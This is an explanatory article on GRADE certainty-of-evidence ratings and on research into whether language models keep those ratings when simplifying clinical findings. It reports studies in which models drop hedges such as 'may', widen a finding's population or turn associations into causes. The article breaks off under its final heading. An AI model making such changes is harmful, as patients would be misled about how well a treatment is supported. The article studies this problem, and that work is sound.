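# Preserving the certainty of evidence when language models simplify clinical findings for patients

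## Certainty of evidence and plain-language summaries

Certainty of evidence is how confident researchers are in an estimate of a treatment's effect. Reviewers of medical research usually grade it as high, moderate, low or very low and report the grade beside the finding. Patients who read a plain-language version need both the finding and the grade. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write that version in seconds, but they may leave out the grade.

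Antibiotics can cause diarrhoea in children, and probiotics, which are supplements of live microbes, might prevent it. Here is a finding about children over five, first with its certainty and then without:

> Probiotics may reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics.

> Probiotics reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics.

*Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers behind both sentences in a sample table for Cochrane review authors. (Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on one question.) In four trials with 624 children over five, 11.2% had diarrhoea without probiotics and 9% with them. But the confidence interval, the range in which the true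 effect plausibly lies, ran from 5.3 percentage points fewer cases to 2.4 points more, and many children had dropped out. The reviewers rated the certainty low. The second sentence is therefore a stronger claim than the trials support, although it is as readable as the first and gets the treatment, the patients and the direction of the effect right.

### How GRADE rates an outcome

The reviewers used GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that a working group began developing in 2000. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have since adopted it.

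GRADE users rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome separately, so one review can carry several different ratings. In *GRADE guidelines* (2011), Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues illustrated this with antibiotics for children's middle-ear infections. Antibiotics reduced the number of children still in pain after two to seven days from 257 to 185 per 1,000, and the certainty was high. Antibiotics also raised the number with vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash from 113 to 156 per 1,000, but the certainty was only moderate because the size of the increase varied between trials. A summary that simply calls the evidence on these antibiotics "strong" omits the lower certainty about side effects.

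The rating begins with the type of study. Randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance, start at high certainty. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, start at low, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their health. Reviewers who assess observational studies with a newer tool called ROBINS-I may start them at high, but they should then generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, which brings the rating down to low.

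Raters then look for five kinds of problem. They usually lower the rating by one level for each problem and by two for a very serious one, though no rating can fall below very low.

Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they were getting or many of them leaving before the end. Schünemann and colleagues describe an analysis of surgery for a slipped disc that rested on a single trial. Its investigators had not properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get, and the surgeons graded the results themselves, knowing which patients had had the operation. These faults were enough to lower the certainty of the evidence by two levels.

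Inconsistency means that the studies found widely different effects and nobody can explain why. Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the available studies. In the ear-infection review, for example, parents would want to know about hearing, but the trials measured the movement of the eardrum, so the reviewers lowered the certainty to moderate.

Imprecision arises when studies have too few patients, or too few events such as deaths, to give a narrow estimate of the effect. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lower dose of steroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the confidence interval ranged from 60 fewer to 36 more. When an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, reviewers lower the certainty rating by two levels.

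Publication bias, the fifth problem, is the hardest to detect because it concerns studies that were never published. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they had been positive. Raters rarely have such a complete register, so they often have to rely on indirect signs, such as a set of small trials that all had industry funding.

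Raters can also raise the certainty of evidence, mostly for observational studies. One reason is a large effect, which hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain fully. Raters may add one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles or halves a risk, and two if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. In studies of infant sleep, the odds of sudden infant death were about four and a half times as high for babies lying on their fronts, which would justify one extra level. Another reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. The Cochrane guidance adds a third, which applies when an effect appears even though every plausible bias would have hidden it. Core GRADE, a simplified version that the *BMJ* published in seven papers in 2025, keeps only the first two.

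The GRADE working group defines the four final levels by how close the true effect is thought to be to the estimate. At high certainty, raters are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, it is probably close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is. Authors often reprint these definitions under their tables, as in *Corticosteroids for improving patient-relevant outcomes in HELLP syndrome*, a review about a dangerous complication of pregnancy. GRADE also supplies standard sentences for each level, in which "probably" or "likely" indicates moderate certainty and "may" indicates low certainty.

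Core GRADE defines certainty a little differently, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold. The threshold can be zero, if the question is whether the treatment works at all, or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. The choice can change the certainty rating. Steroids for pneumonia led to an estimated 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Raters do not lower the certainty for imprecision if the question is whether steroids prevent any deaths, or if the threshold is 5 fewer deaths per 1,000. They do lower it if the threshold is 10 fewer, because the interval crosses that threshold.

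### An invented example

Suppose reviewers combine six randomised trials of a heart drug (all numbers here are invented). Within a year, 200 of every 1,000 patients go into hospital without the drug and 160 do with it. That is 40 fewer, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 5 fewer. The reviewers decide that patients would care about a reduction of 20 per 1,000 or more. Since 40 is above 20, they rate their confidence that the drug makes an important difference.

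The reviewers start at high certainty because the trials were randomised. The trials that contribute 70% of the weight in the combined result had serious flaws that could exaggerate the benefit, so the reviewers lower the rating to moderate. They don't lower it for inconsistency or indirectness, because the six trials agree with each other, enrolled the right kind of patient and counted hospital admissions directly. They do lower it to low for imprecision, because the interval includes reductions smaller than 20. They find no sign of missing studies and conclude that the drug may bring an important reduction in hospital admissions.

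If they had asked only whether the drug reduces admissions at all, the interval would not have crossed the threshold. The certainty would have stayed moderate, and they could have written that the drug probably reduces admissions. Both conclusions are correct, but an editor or language model that combines "probably" from one with "important" from the other makes a claim that neither rating supports.

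Rating the certainty of evidence requires judgement. In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) accept that competent raters will sometimes disagree, and present the system as a way to make judgements explicit so that others can inspect them. The person who simplifies a finding has a narrower job, which is to pass on the raters' judgement.

### What certainty is not

Certainty is easy to confuse with the size of an effect. In the Cochrane guidance's table on compression stockings for long flights, passengers who wore stockings scored an average of 4.7 points lower on a 0-to-10 swelling scale than those who did not. Although the difference was large, the reviewers rated the certainty low because nobody had validated the scale and the trials had not blinded the measurement. Conversely, in the ear-infection review, antibiotics made little difference to pain in the first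 24 hours, and the certainty of that result was high.

The same row on stockings shows how certainty of evidence differs from statistical uncertainty, which is the imprecision that a confidence interval measures. The estimate for swelling was precise, with a very narrow interval of 4.5 to 4.9 points. But a confidence interval reflects only random error, and a larger sample does not correct for a bad measuring scale. Imprecision is one of five reasons for low certainty, so a precise estimate can still have low certainty for another reason.

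Statistical language can also hide a strong finding. *When and how to update systematic reviews* describes a Cochrane review of iron supplements in places with malaria, where people worried that iron might make the disease more common. The first version reported no significant difference between iron and placebo, which could mean either that iron is safe or that the trials were too small to tell. The update applied GRADE and could conclude, with high certainty, that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

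A third mistake is to confuse the certainty of evidence with the strength of a recommendation. Guideline panels consider certainty along with other factors when deciding how firmly to recommend a treatment. After a first unexplained blood clot, trials show with high certainty that staying on warfarin prevents further clots, but they also show that it causes bleeding. Patients weigh that trade-off differently, so the *GRADE Handbook* advises a weak recommendation. For sepsis, the handbook expects panels to strongly recommend prompt antibiotics even though the evidence is of low certainty and no trial has compared prompt with delayed treatment, because the benefits so clearly outweigh the downsides. Cases like sepsis are exceptions. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises that strong recommendations should generally rest on high or moderate certainty. Still, a reader cannot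 safely infer one from the other, so "doctors strongly recommend this" is a poor way to simplify "the evidence is strong".

Finally, a certainty rating describes the evidence available at the time, not whether the claim is true, and new evidence can overturn a claim that looked well supported. Several studies once found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to have pancreatic cancer. Such a gradient normally supports a causal link. As Guyatt, Wang and colleagues recount, the actual cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee, and heavy smokers drank the most. These studies were observational, so their certainty would have started low, but later randomised trials also often fail to confirm large effects found in early ones.

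Weak studies can also be right. Two flawed trials suggested that premature babies given colostrum, the first milk after birth, reached full feeding about three and a half days sooner than those given a placebo. In four sounder trials, the difference was about four days. The flaws put the first two trials at risk of bias but apparently didn't distort their results much.

A simplified text should therefore be judged against the certainty rating in its source. If a model drops the "may" from the sentence about probiotics, it has misreported the evidence, even if a large trial later shows that they do work in older children.

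### Plain language summaries and how models came to write them

A plain language summary is a short account of a study or review for readers without medical training, including patients, carers and policymakers. Systematic review authors have traditionally written their own summaries, often because a funder or publisher requires one. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models* (Mijatović, 2026) gives the median length of a Cochrane summary as 345 words. Within that length, authors should make the findings and their certainty clear and let readers decide for themselves what to do.

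Conveying the certainty of evidence in plain language is difficult, and people did not always manage it before chatbots existed. Mijatović used a set of 4,405 Cochrane summaries published up to 2019, which two experts had sorted by how conclusive they were. Only 9.7% had a firm conclusion about whether the treatment was effective or safe. Another 27.3% leaned one way or reported no difference, but on weak evidence. The remaining 63% were unclear. Some of these were justifiably unclear because the reviewers had found no eligible trials. Others contained no opinion, or no conclusion that a reader could make out.

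Writing these summaries is also slow for researchers trained in technical prose, so having a language model write the first draft is an obvious idea. Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*. They gave Claude 2, which Anthropic launched in July 2023 and has long since replaced, the executive summaries of ten evidence reviews from a US government health research agency. They asked for plain language, inclusive wording and the active voice, and specified a reading level, length and structure. Every draft was under the 850-word limit, and half met the target reading level. They concluded that such drafts were promising but would probably need a human to check them.

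The specifications they describe do not include certainty of evidence, and their scoring form had no separate item for it. A draft that changed "may reduce" to "reduces" could have lost marks for accuracy of results, but only if the assessor counted the change as an error. This was a small feasibility study, so it would be unfair to expect too much of it. Still, when instructions ask for short, clear and active sentences and do not mention certainty, words like "may" and "probably" can seem like faults.

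Patients can do the same thing without a publisher by pasting a paper into a chatbot and asking what it means, and no editor sees the answer first. The pasted text may not contain a certainty rating. GRADE applies to a whole body of evidence, so the report of a single trial will not normally have a rating, and the model has only the paper's caveats to work from. A systematic review is more likely to include ratings, but a patient who pastes only the conclusions may leave out the table that contains them.

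A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. It chooses each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, while higher values produce more varied text. Ovelman and colleagues noticed that Claude's sentence constructions sometimes changed when they reused the same prompt on the same review. Most such changes are harmless, but when a single word conveys how certain a finding is, two runs of the same prompt could give two patients different accounts of the same evidence.

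## Wording that tells a reader how certain a finding is

The GRADE working group calls its standard sentences informative statements. Each one combines the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence for it. In "vitamin D probably reduces falls", the verb "reduces" gives the size and "probably" gives the certainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, published the current list, which amounts to a grid. This is one version of it for a treatment that lowers a risk:

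| Effect size | High certainty | Moderate certainty | Low certainty | Very low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | results in a large reduction | probably results in a large reduction | may result in a large reduction | the evidence is very uncertain |
| Moderate | reduces | probably reduces | may reduce | the evidence is very uncertain |
| Small but important | reduces slightly | probably reduces slightly | may reduce slightly | the evidence is very uncertain |
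| Trivial or none | results in little to no difference | probably results in little to no difference | may result in little to no difference | the evidence is very uncertain |

Writers can use "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may".

To choose a row, reviewers need thresholds for small, moderate and large effects, and they should apply them to absolute numbers. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of hip fracture by 16%. If 20 in 1,000 people would break a hip in a year without it, the treatment prevents 3 fractures per 1,000, which most people would consider small. If 200 in 1,000 would, it prevents 32, which many would consider moderate to large. The same percentage therefore belongs in different rows for patients with different baseline risks.

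The row depends on the best estimate, not the confidence interval, because reviewers already account for the interval when they rate certainty. A wide interval can change "reduces" to "may reduce", but it does not make the effect smaller.

*There is life beyond the statistical significance* reports that Cochrane has adopted the grid, and the US blog of the GRADE Working Group describes the language as simple enough for plain language summaries. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) presents Core GRADE as an answer to two decades of scattered and partly outdated guidance. In *Core GRADE 6*, Guyatt, Yao and colleagues (2025) include a plain language summary among the essential contents of a summary of findings table, which lists the effect and certainty for each outcome. Anyone who rewrites the plain sentence can check it against the numbers and the rating in the same table. Guyatt, Yao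 and colleagues also ask for the units and the smallest important difference when trials have measured an outcome on different scales. Without that information, a writer cannot tell which row of the grid an effect belongs in.

### How researchers chose the words

The first version of the statements, from 2010, used "will", "probably", "may" and "we are uncertain". Its developers had earlier tried six categories of effect size and qualifiers that varied with the reason for doubt. For example, they used "we are very uncertain" when certainty was low because of imprecision alone, and "possibly" when it was low because of both imprecision and risk of bias. They dropped this scheme because the certainty level already takes every reason into account. As a result, the statements show how certain a finding is but not why.

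Users later complained that the four statements were too restrictive. Santesso and colleagues drew up a longer list and held three workshops in 2016 and 2017. At each, roughly 20 to 40 specialists in reviews and guidelines discussed how they would word real results. In 2018 the researchers surveyed 110 people, who rated statements about five results as unacceptable, acceptable or ideal. The researchers had decided in advance to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable. The percentages below come from the 91 respondents outside the project group.

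One of the five results was low-certainty evidence that probiotics greatly reduce diarrhoea in children. Only 10% of respondents rejected "may" for this finding, but 52% rejected "likely", 50% rejected "appear to" and 57% rejected "the evidence suggests". The researchers kept "likely" for moderate certainty, where few people objected to it, and deleted "appears", which some respondents thought sounded supernatural. They also kept "the evidence suggests" despite its 57% rejection rate, partly because some written comments favoured it. That decision is hard to reconcile with their own rule, and "may" looks like the safer choice.

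"We are uncertain" became "the evidence is uncertain", since the problem lies in the studies rather than in the authors' state of mind. Nearly half of respondents rejected "a small possible unimportant reduction", whose many qualifiers make it hard to follow. For a result close to zero, about four in ten rejected "do not reduce" and about one in five rejected "little to no difference". Several respondents commented that a study cannot show that an effect is completely absent, but "does not reduce" remains on the list as an option.

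Of the 85 people who answered the question, 84 agreed that conclusions should reflect both effect size and certainty.

Most of the survey's respondents were experts. About 72% described themselves as methodologists and only 13% as readers of reviews, and the researchers did not set out to recruit patients. The survey therefore shows which words specialists will accept. The trials covered later examine whether patients understand them. Even among these specialists, Dutch speakers said they could not easily tell "likely" from "probably", and one respondent who studied the communication of uncertainty preferred to state the strength of the evidence directly, because people interpret everyday words so differently.

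### A worked example: free cataract surgery

Santesso and colleagues illustrate why the qualifier matters with a finding from *Interventions to improve access to cataract surgical services* (Ramke, Petkovic and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review about low- and middle-income countries. A trial in rural China compared free cataract surgery with low-cost surgery (about US$38). Of the 86 people who received only a reminder about the low-cost surgery, 13 had it. Of the 269 who could have surgery free, some of whom also had help with transport, 79 did.

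When surgery is not free, 15% of people have it, compared with 29% when it is free. The risk ratio is 1.94, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.31. In the review's table, these rates are 150 and 291 per 1,000. The increase is 141 per 1,000, but it could plausibly be as small as 21 or as large as 347.

Starting from high certainty, Ramke and colleagues took off one level for imprecision. The interval was wide, and it should have been wider still, because the trial had randomised whole communities while the analysis treated each person as independent. They took off another level for indirectness, because results from rural China may not apply elsewhere. That left low certainty. They judged the increase to be important, so a faithful sentence would be:

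> In low- and middle-income countries, making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost may increase the number of people who have it.

Writers can leave out the comparison when it is standard care, which is how the reviewers classified the low-cost operation. It is worth keeping here, since readers might otherwise assume that the alternative was surgery at full price. Each of these rewrites introduces one error:

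| Error | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Qualifier dropped | In low- and middle-income countries, making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost increases the number of people who have it. |
| Effect enlarged | In low- and middle-income countries, making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost may lead most people with cataracts to have it. |
| Population widened | Around the world, making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost may increase the number of people who have it. |
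| Advice added | In low- and middle-income countries, making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost may increase the number of people who have it, so governments should abolish the fee. |
| Doubt exaggerated | In low- and middle-income countries, nobody knows whether making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost affects the number of people who have it. |

Without "may", the sentence makes a high-certainty claim, two levels above the rating. Experts make this mistake too, as when Ramke and colleagues concluded that in one rural Chinese setting, dropping the fee "was an effective strategy to increase uptake of services". Naming the setting addresses the indirectness but not the imprecision, so the narrower claim still needs a qualifier.

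The claim about "most people" is wrong because about seven in ten of those offered free surgery did not have it. "May nearly double" would match the estimate, but a reader who does not know the starting figure was 15% could imagine a much bigger change.

Widening the population is a subtler error. The trial took place only in rural China, but Cochrane's plain language summary of the review applies the finding to all low- and middle-income countries. This is defensible because the reviewers had lowered the certainty rating to account for that wider population, and the summary mentions where the evidence came from. But the reviewers did not rate the finding for rich countries, so their rating does not cover a claim about people "around the world".

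The review found too little evidence to show which measures improve access to surgery, so it gives no basis for the added advice. A government would also have to consider the cost. The wording "nobody knows" matches very low certainty. One randomised trial with a wide interval is weak evidence, but every value in that interval is an increase, and readers should be told about it.

### A test of preservation

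A summary preserves the certainty of a finding if someone who reads only the summary can tell which effect-size category and certainty level the reviewers chose. The summary must also describe the same treatment, comparison, people and outcome as the source, because reviewers rate the certainty of a specific claim.

By this test, the sentence without "may" fails because it overstates certainty, and the one with "nobody knows" fails because it understates it. The sentence about "most people" fails on effect size, and the one with "around the world" applies the right row and level to the wrong claim. The sentence with advice passes because it keeps "may increase", but the advice is an unsupported addition that only a separate check would catch.

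A test of certainty should include effect size because a rating means little without the claim it qualifies. "The evidence on free cataract surgery is of low certainty" gives the right level, but a reader cannot tell whether free surgery seems to help. The level of certainty can also depend on the effect size. For example, the invented heart drug "probably" reduced admissions but only "may" have reduced them by an important amount.

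The test has to count understatement as a failure, as well as overstatement. Otherwise, a language model could pass by putting "may" in front of every verb. Readers then couldn't tell a treatment supported by several sound trials from one supported by a single weak trial, and they might turn down a treatment that works because the summary made it seem doubtful.

This definition assumes a reader who knows the grid, so the test measures the wording of a summary, not how well a particular patient understands it. A summary can also pass by giving the numbers and naming the level of certainty, as in "low-certainty evidence", which Santesso and colleagues also allow. The level is then easier to recover because it does not depend on a reader's sense of what "may" means.

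Some organisations use different phrases for the four levels of certainty. The *European reference network for rare inherited congenital anomalies (ERNICA) evidence based guideline* on gastroschisis, a birth defect of the abdominal wall, uses "it has been shown" for high certainty, "it is likely" for moderate, "there are indications" for low and "there are cautious indications" for very low. Few readers would guess the last two levels without the key, so a summary that copies such phrases should include the key or name the level. A model can change "there are indications" to "may" without changing the certainty.

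A difference of one level, as when "probably" becomes "may", normally counts as a failure. The exception is a finding that the source describes as borderline. Certainty is a continuum, and raters sometimes place a body of evidence on the border between two levels. Santesso and colleagues let authors use the wording for either level in that case, so a summary should pass with either.

If the source doesn't rate certainty, there is no rating to recover. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, uses GRADE wording where the reviews rated certainty and otherwise reports only whether there was a statistical difference. A summary that adds "probably" to an unrated finding may sound careful, but a reader who knows GRADE wording would take the word to mean that the finding was rated as moderate certainty.

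### Hard cases

"May" has more than one meaning in ordinary English. Some survey respondents worried that people would read "may reduce" as "may or may not reduce", which doesn't convey that the evidence favours a reduction. "May not" is worse, because a reader could take it to mean only that success is not guaranteed, which is true of almost any treatment. For example, Cochrane's cataract summary states that offering more information or counselling "may not improve" the uptake of surgery. In the trial behind this statement, 364 people per 1,000 had surgery with counselling and 340 without, and the reviewers concluded, with low certainty, that counselling had little or no effect. "May make little or no difference" would remove the ambiguity about the effect. The summary also adds "low-certainty evidence" in brackets, so readers can see the certainty level however they understand "may".

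For evidence of very low certainty, the final list of wordings lets authors choose whether to give the direction of the effect. One example in the survey was cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in military personnel with post-traumatic stress disorder. The therapy lowered depression by 8 points on a 100-point scale, but the interval ran from 21 points lower to 12 points higher, and the evidence came from only 91 people in studies with serious flaws. About 37% of respondents rejected "may reduce depression slightly more than no therapy but we are uncertain", while only 14% rejected "we are uncertain about whether" it does. Some members of the project group still wanted to give the direction, and one noted that most evidence in their field was of very low certainty.

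Both "may reduce depression, but the evidence is very uncertain" and "the evidence is very uncertain about the effect on depression" pass the test, because a reader needs to recover only the certainty, and the grid has one statement of very low certainty for all effect sizes. The first wording, which gives a direction, is easier to damage. If an editor or model shortens it to "may reduce depression", it becomes a standard statement of low certainty, one level too high, and nothing looks wrong. Shortening the second wording in the same way leaves no finding.

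"No evidence of an effect" leaves open whether there is an effect, whereas "evidence of no effect" answers that question, as the updated review of iron and malaria did. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that improves quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, where an improvement of 1 point matters to patients. The interval runs from 1.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, and the certainty is low. The correct statement is that the treatment may increase quality of life, although many authors would report no effect because the interval includes zero. If the improvement were 0.3 points with a similarly wide interval, the correct statement would be that the treatment may have little to no effect.

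One respondent objected to the second kind of statement. When an interval is wide enough to include an important benefit or harm, a difference that matters hasn't been ruled out, so "little to no difference" could mislead people. The objection has some force because the grid conveys this doubt only through the word "may". A summary that drops the word presents an uncertain result as a firm finding of little to no difference.

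Review authors also err in the other direction. *Beyond statistical significance* covered 2,337 Cochrane reviews and identified 139 cases in which authors emphasised a meaningful difference in a result that was not statistically significant. They used qualifying words in 67% of these cases, but in 27% they flatly claimed that one treatment was better or more harmful.

"No evidence" can also mean that nobody measured the outcome. Neither trial in the cataract review reported whether blindness became less common. In its summary, Cochrane correctly wrote that there was no evidence on what happened to levels of cataract in the community. If a model shortened that to "there is no evidence that free surgery reduces blindness", readers could easily conclude that researchers had looked for a reduction and found none.

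When one summary covers several outcomes, the certainty of each needs its own wording. In the ear-infection review, certainty was high for pain and moderate for side effects, so a faithful summary would be "antibiotics reduce pain after a few days but probably increase side effects". "Antibiotics probably reduce pain and increase side effects" understates the certainty about pain and leaves it unclear whether "probably" applies to the side effects.

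A summary therefore passes only if every outcome in it does, but Santesso and colleagues warn that applying their statements automatically could produce a monotonous list. Writers can group outcomes that share a level of certainty, for instance by putting everything the treatment "probably" does in one sentence. They can also leave out minor outcomes, as long as they don't drop harms while keeping benefits.

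## Overstated and understated findings in model-written summaries

A summary can overstate a finding by making it sound more certain, applying it to more people, or presenting an association as a cause. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for telling these errors apart. The researchers gave 14 language models clinical questions and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation from a medical guideline. One of the models also judged each claim against its quotation.

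The judge first decided whether the quotation made the claim's point at all. If it didn't, the claim was an unsupported addition. If it did, but the claim went further, the judge chose one of three labels:

| Label | What the claim does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength inflation | Raises the strength or certainty of the quoted point, or drops its hedge | "May suggest" becomes a statement of fact |
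| Scope inflation | Widens or drops the population that the quotation specifies | Advice for people with diabetes becomes advice for everyone |
| Causal upgrade | Turns an association into a cause | "Coffee drinkers had more cancer" becomes "coffee causes cancer" |

If several labels fit a claim, the judge assigned only one, choosing causal upgrade first, then scope inflation, then strength inflation. A claim that widened the population and dropped a hedge therefore counted only as scope inflation.

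The guidelines came from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. A model wrote 222 questions from them, and all 14 models answered from the same guideline sections in two or three sentences. Together they produced 7,049 claims, each with at least one accurate quotation. The judge's counts add up to 293 cases of strength inflation (4.2%), 115 of scope inflation (1.6%) and 12 causal upgrades (0.2%). Strength inflation ranged from 1.7% of claims for GPT-5.4 mini to 7.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was 2.7% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 6.2% for the larger Claude Opus 5.

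These rates are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand as fully, partly or not supported by the quotation, and agreed with the judge on about nine in ten. They did not check the judge's choice of error label. A different judge model found 20 cases of strength inflation by Claude Opus 5 instead of 40. The models that wrote the claims had also read whole guideline sections, so a claim that went beyond its short quotation might have matched a firmer sentence nearby.

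Zhang and colleagues' definition of strength inflation also covers strengthened recommendations, such as "may consider" changed to "should". Guidelines contain many recommendations, so some of the 293 cases probably did not change the stated certainty of the evidence.

### How often models broaden a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) report much higher figures for ordinary summaries, partly because they counted something different. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, they collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. They classed a text as generalised if its stated results had any of three features. The first was a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was any result in the present tense, since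 the past tense limits a result to the people studied. The third was advice, such as a statement that doctors should recommend a therapy when the finding was that patients benefit from it.

For the abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research papers as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four of the journals were medical (the *Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and four covered science more broadly. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who did not know which were model-written, independently classified 100 of them. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

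Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries were generalised for each model and prompt. The plain prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the accuracy prompt instructed the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
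|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Five of the six models given the accuracy prompt produced more summaries with generalised conclusions. DeepSeek's count nearly doubled, from 46 to 87 in 100. Across models, the prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24, although a difference of seven summaries in 100 could be chance.

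Three of the newer models (ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek) did worse than most older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 did not. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and by each Claude model did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 clinical studies with the short summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other clinicians. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the expert ones (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

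The paper's abstract describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the two percentages. For example, LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts had an odds ratio of 39, but with the plain prompt 89% of them were generalised, about four and a half times the 20% of originals that were. The figure of 4.85 also depends on the mix of models. Two-thirds of the summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, and about 29 for DeepSeek.

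The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower when the temperature setting, which controls randomness, was 0 rather than 0.7.

### Does a broader conclusion claim more certainty?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not use GRADE, and none of their three features measures certainty. GRADE's standard sentence for high certainty, "X reduces the outcome", is a present-tense generic, so "antibiotics reduce pain after a few days" would count as generalised even though it is a faithful summary of the ear-infection review. "Probiotics may reduce diarrhoea" would also count, because "may" does not change the tense or the category. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained words such as "may" and "suggests".

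The coding can also miss a sentence that overstates certainty. If a model changes "probiotics may have reduced diarrhoea" to "probiotics reduced diarrhoea", it drops the hedge but keeps the past tense, so the sentence has none of the three features.

The detailed results for the older models show that the count of generalised summaries depends heavily on tense. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries newly counted as generalised equalled the number that had moved from the past tense to the present. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a text that contains one already counts as generalised on tense alone.

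There is a good reason to care about tense when the source is a single study. "The drug reduced deaths" reports what happened in a trial, whereas "the drug reduces deaths" is the kind of statement that reviewers make after rating all the evidence. A model that moves from one to the other goes beyond its source. But this is closer to scope inflation than to strength inflation, and many of the changes are minor. These are five of the examples in the paper:

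| Original abstract | Model's summary | Effect on certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less obesity-related cancer | It "is associated with" less of it (DeepSeek) | None |
| Coffee with caffeine "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | The results "suggest" that it "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) | Slightly lower, if anything |
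| After joint replacement for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | The study "suggests" that enoxaparin prevents clots better after joint replacement (LLaMA 3.3) | Not higher, but the scope is wider |
| After diabetes in pregnancy, each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" (ChatGPT-4o) | Overstated, through a causal upgrade |
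| A procedure for poor blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" | It is "a safe and effective treatment option" (DeepSeek) | Overstated |

The diabetes example is serious because an association in an observational study normally starts at low certainty, while "lowers" is the wording for high certainty. In the last example, surgeons had shown that they could carry out the procedure, but not that patients do better with it.

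The paper prints nine randomly selected examples, and on this reading only those two clearly overstate certainty. The others change the tense, widen the scope or add advice. For instance, one abstract supported the use of a Mediterranean diet for people with heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". Nine examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why it would be wrong to conclude that 87% of DeepSeek's summaries lost certainty.

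A single summary sentence can also change a finding in several ways. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. "Effective" might be fair if other trials agreed, but the conclusion the model was summarising gave no basis for "safe". The summary also left out the dose, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

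### Tests on newer models

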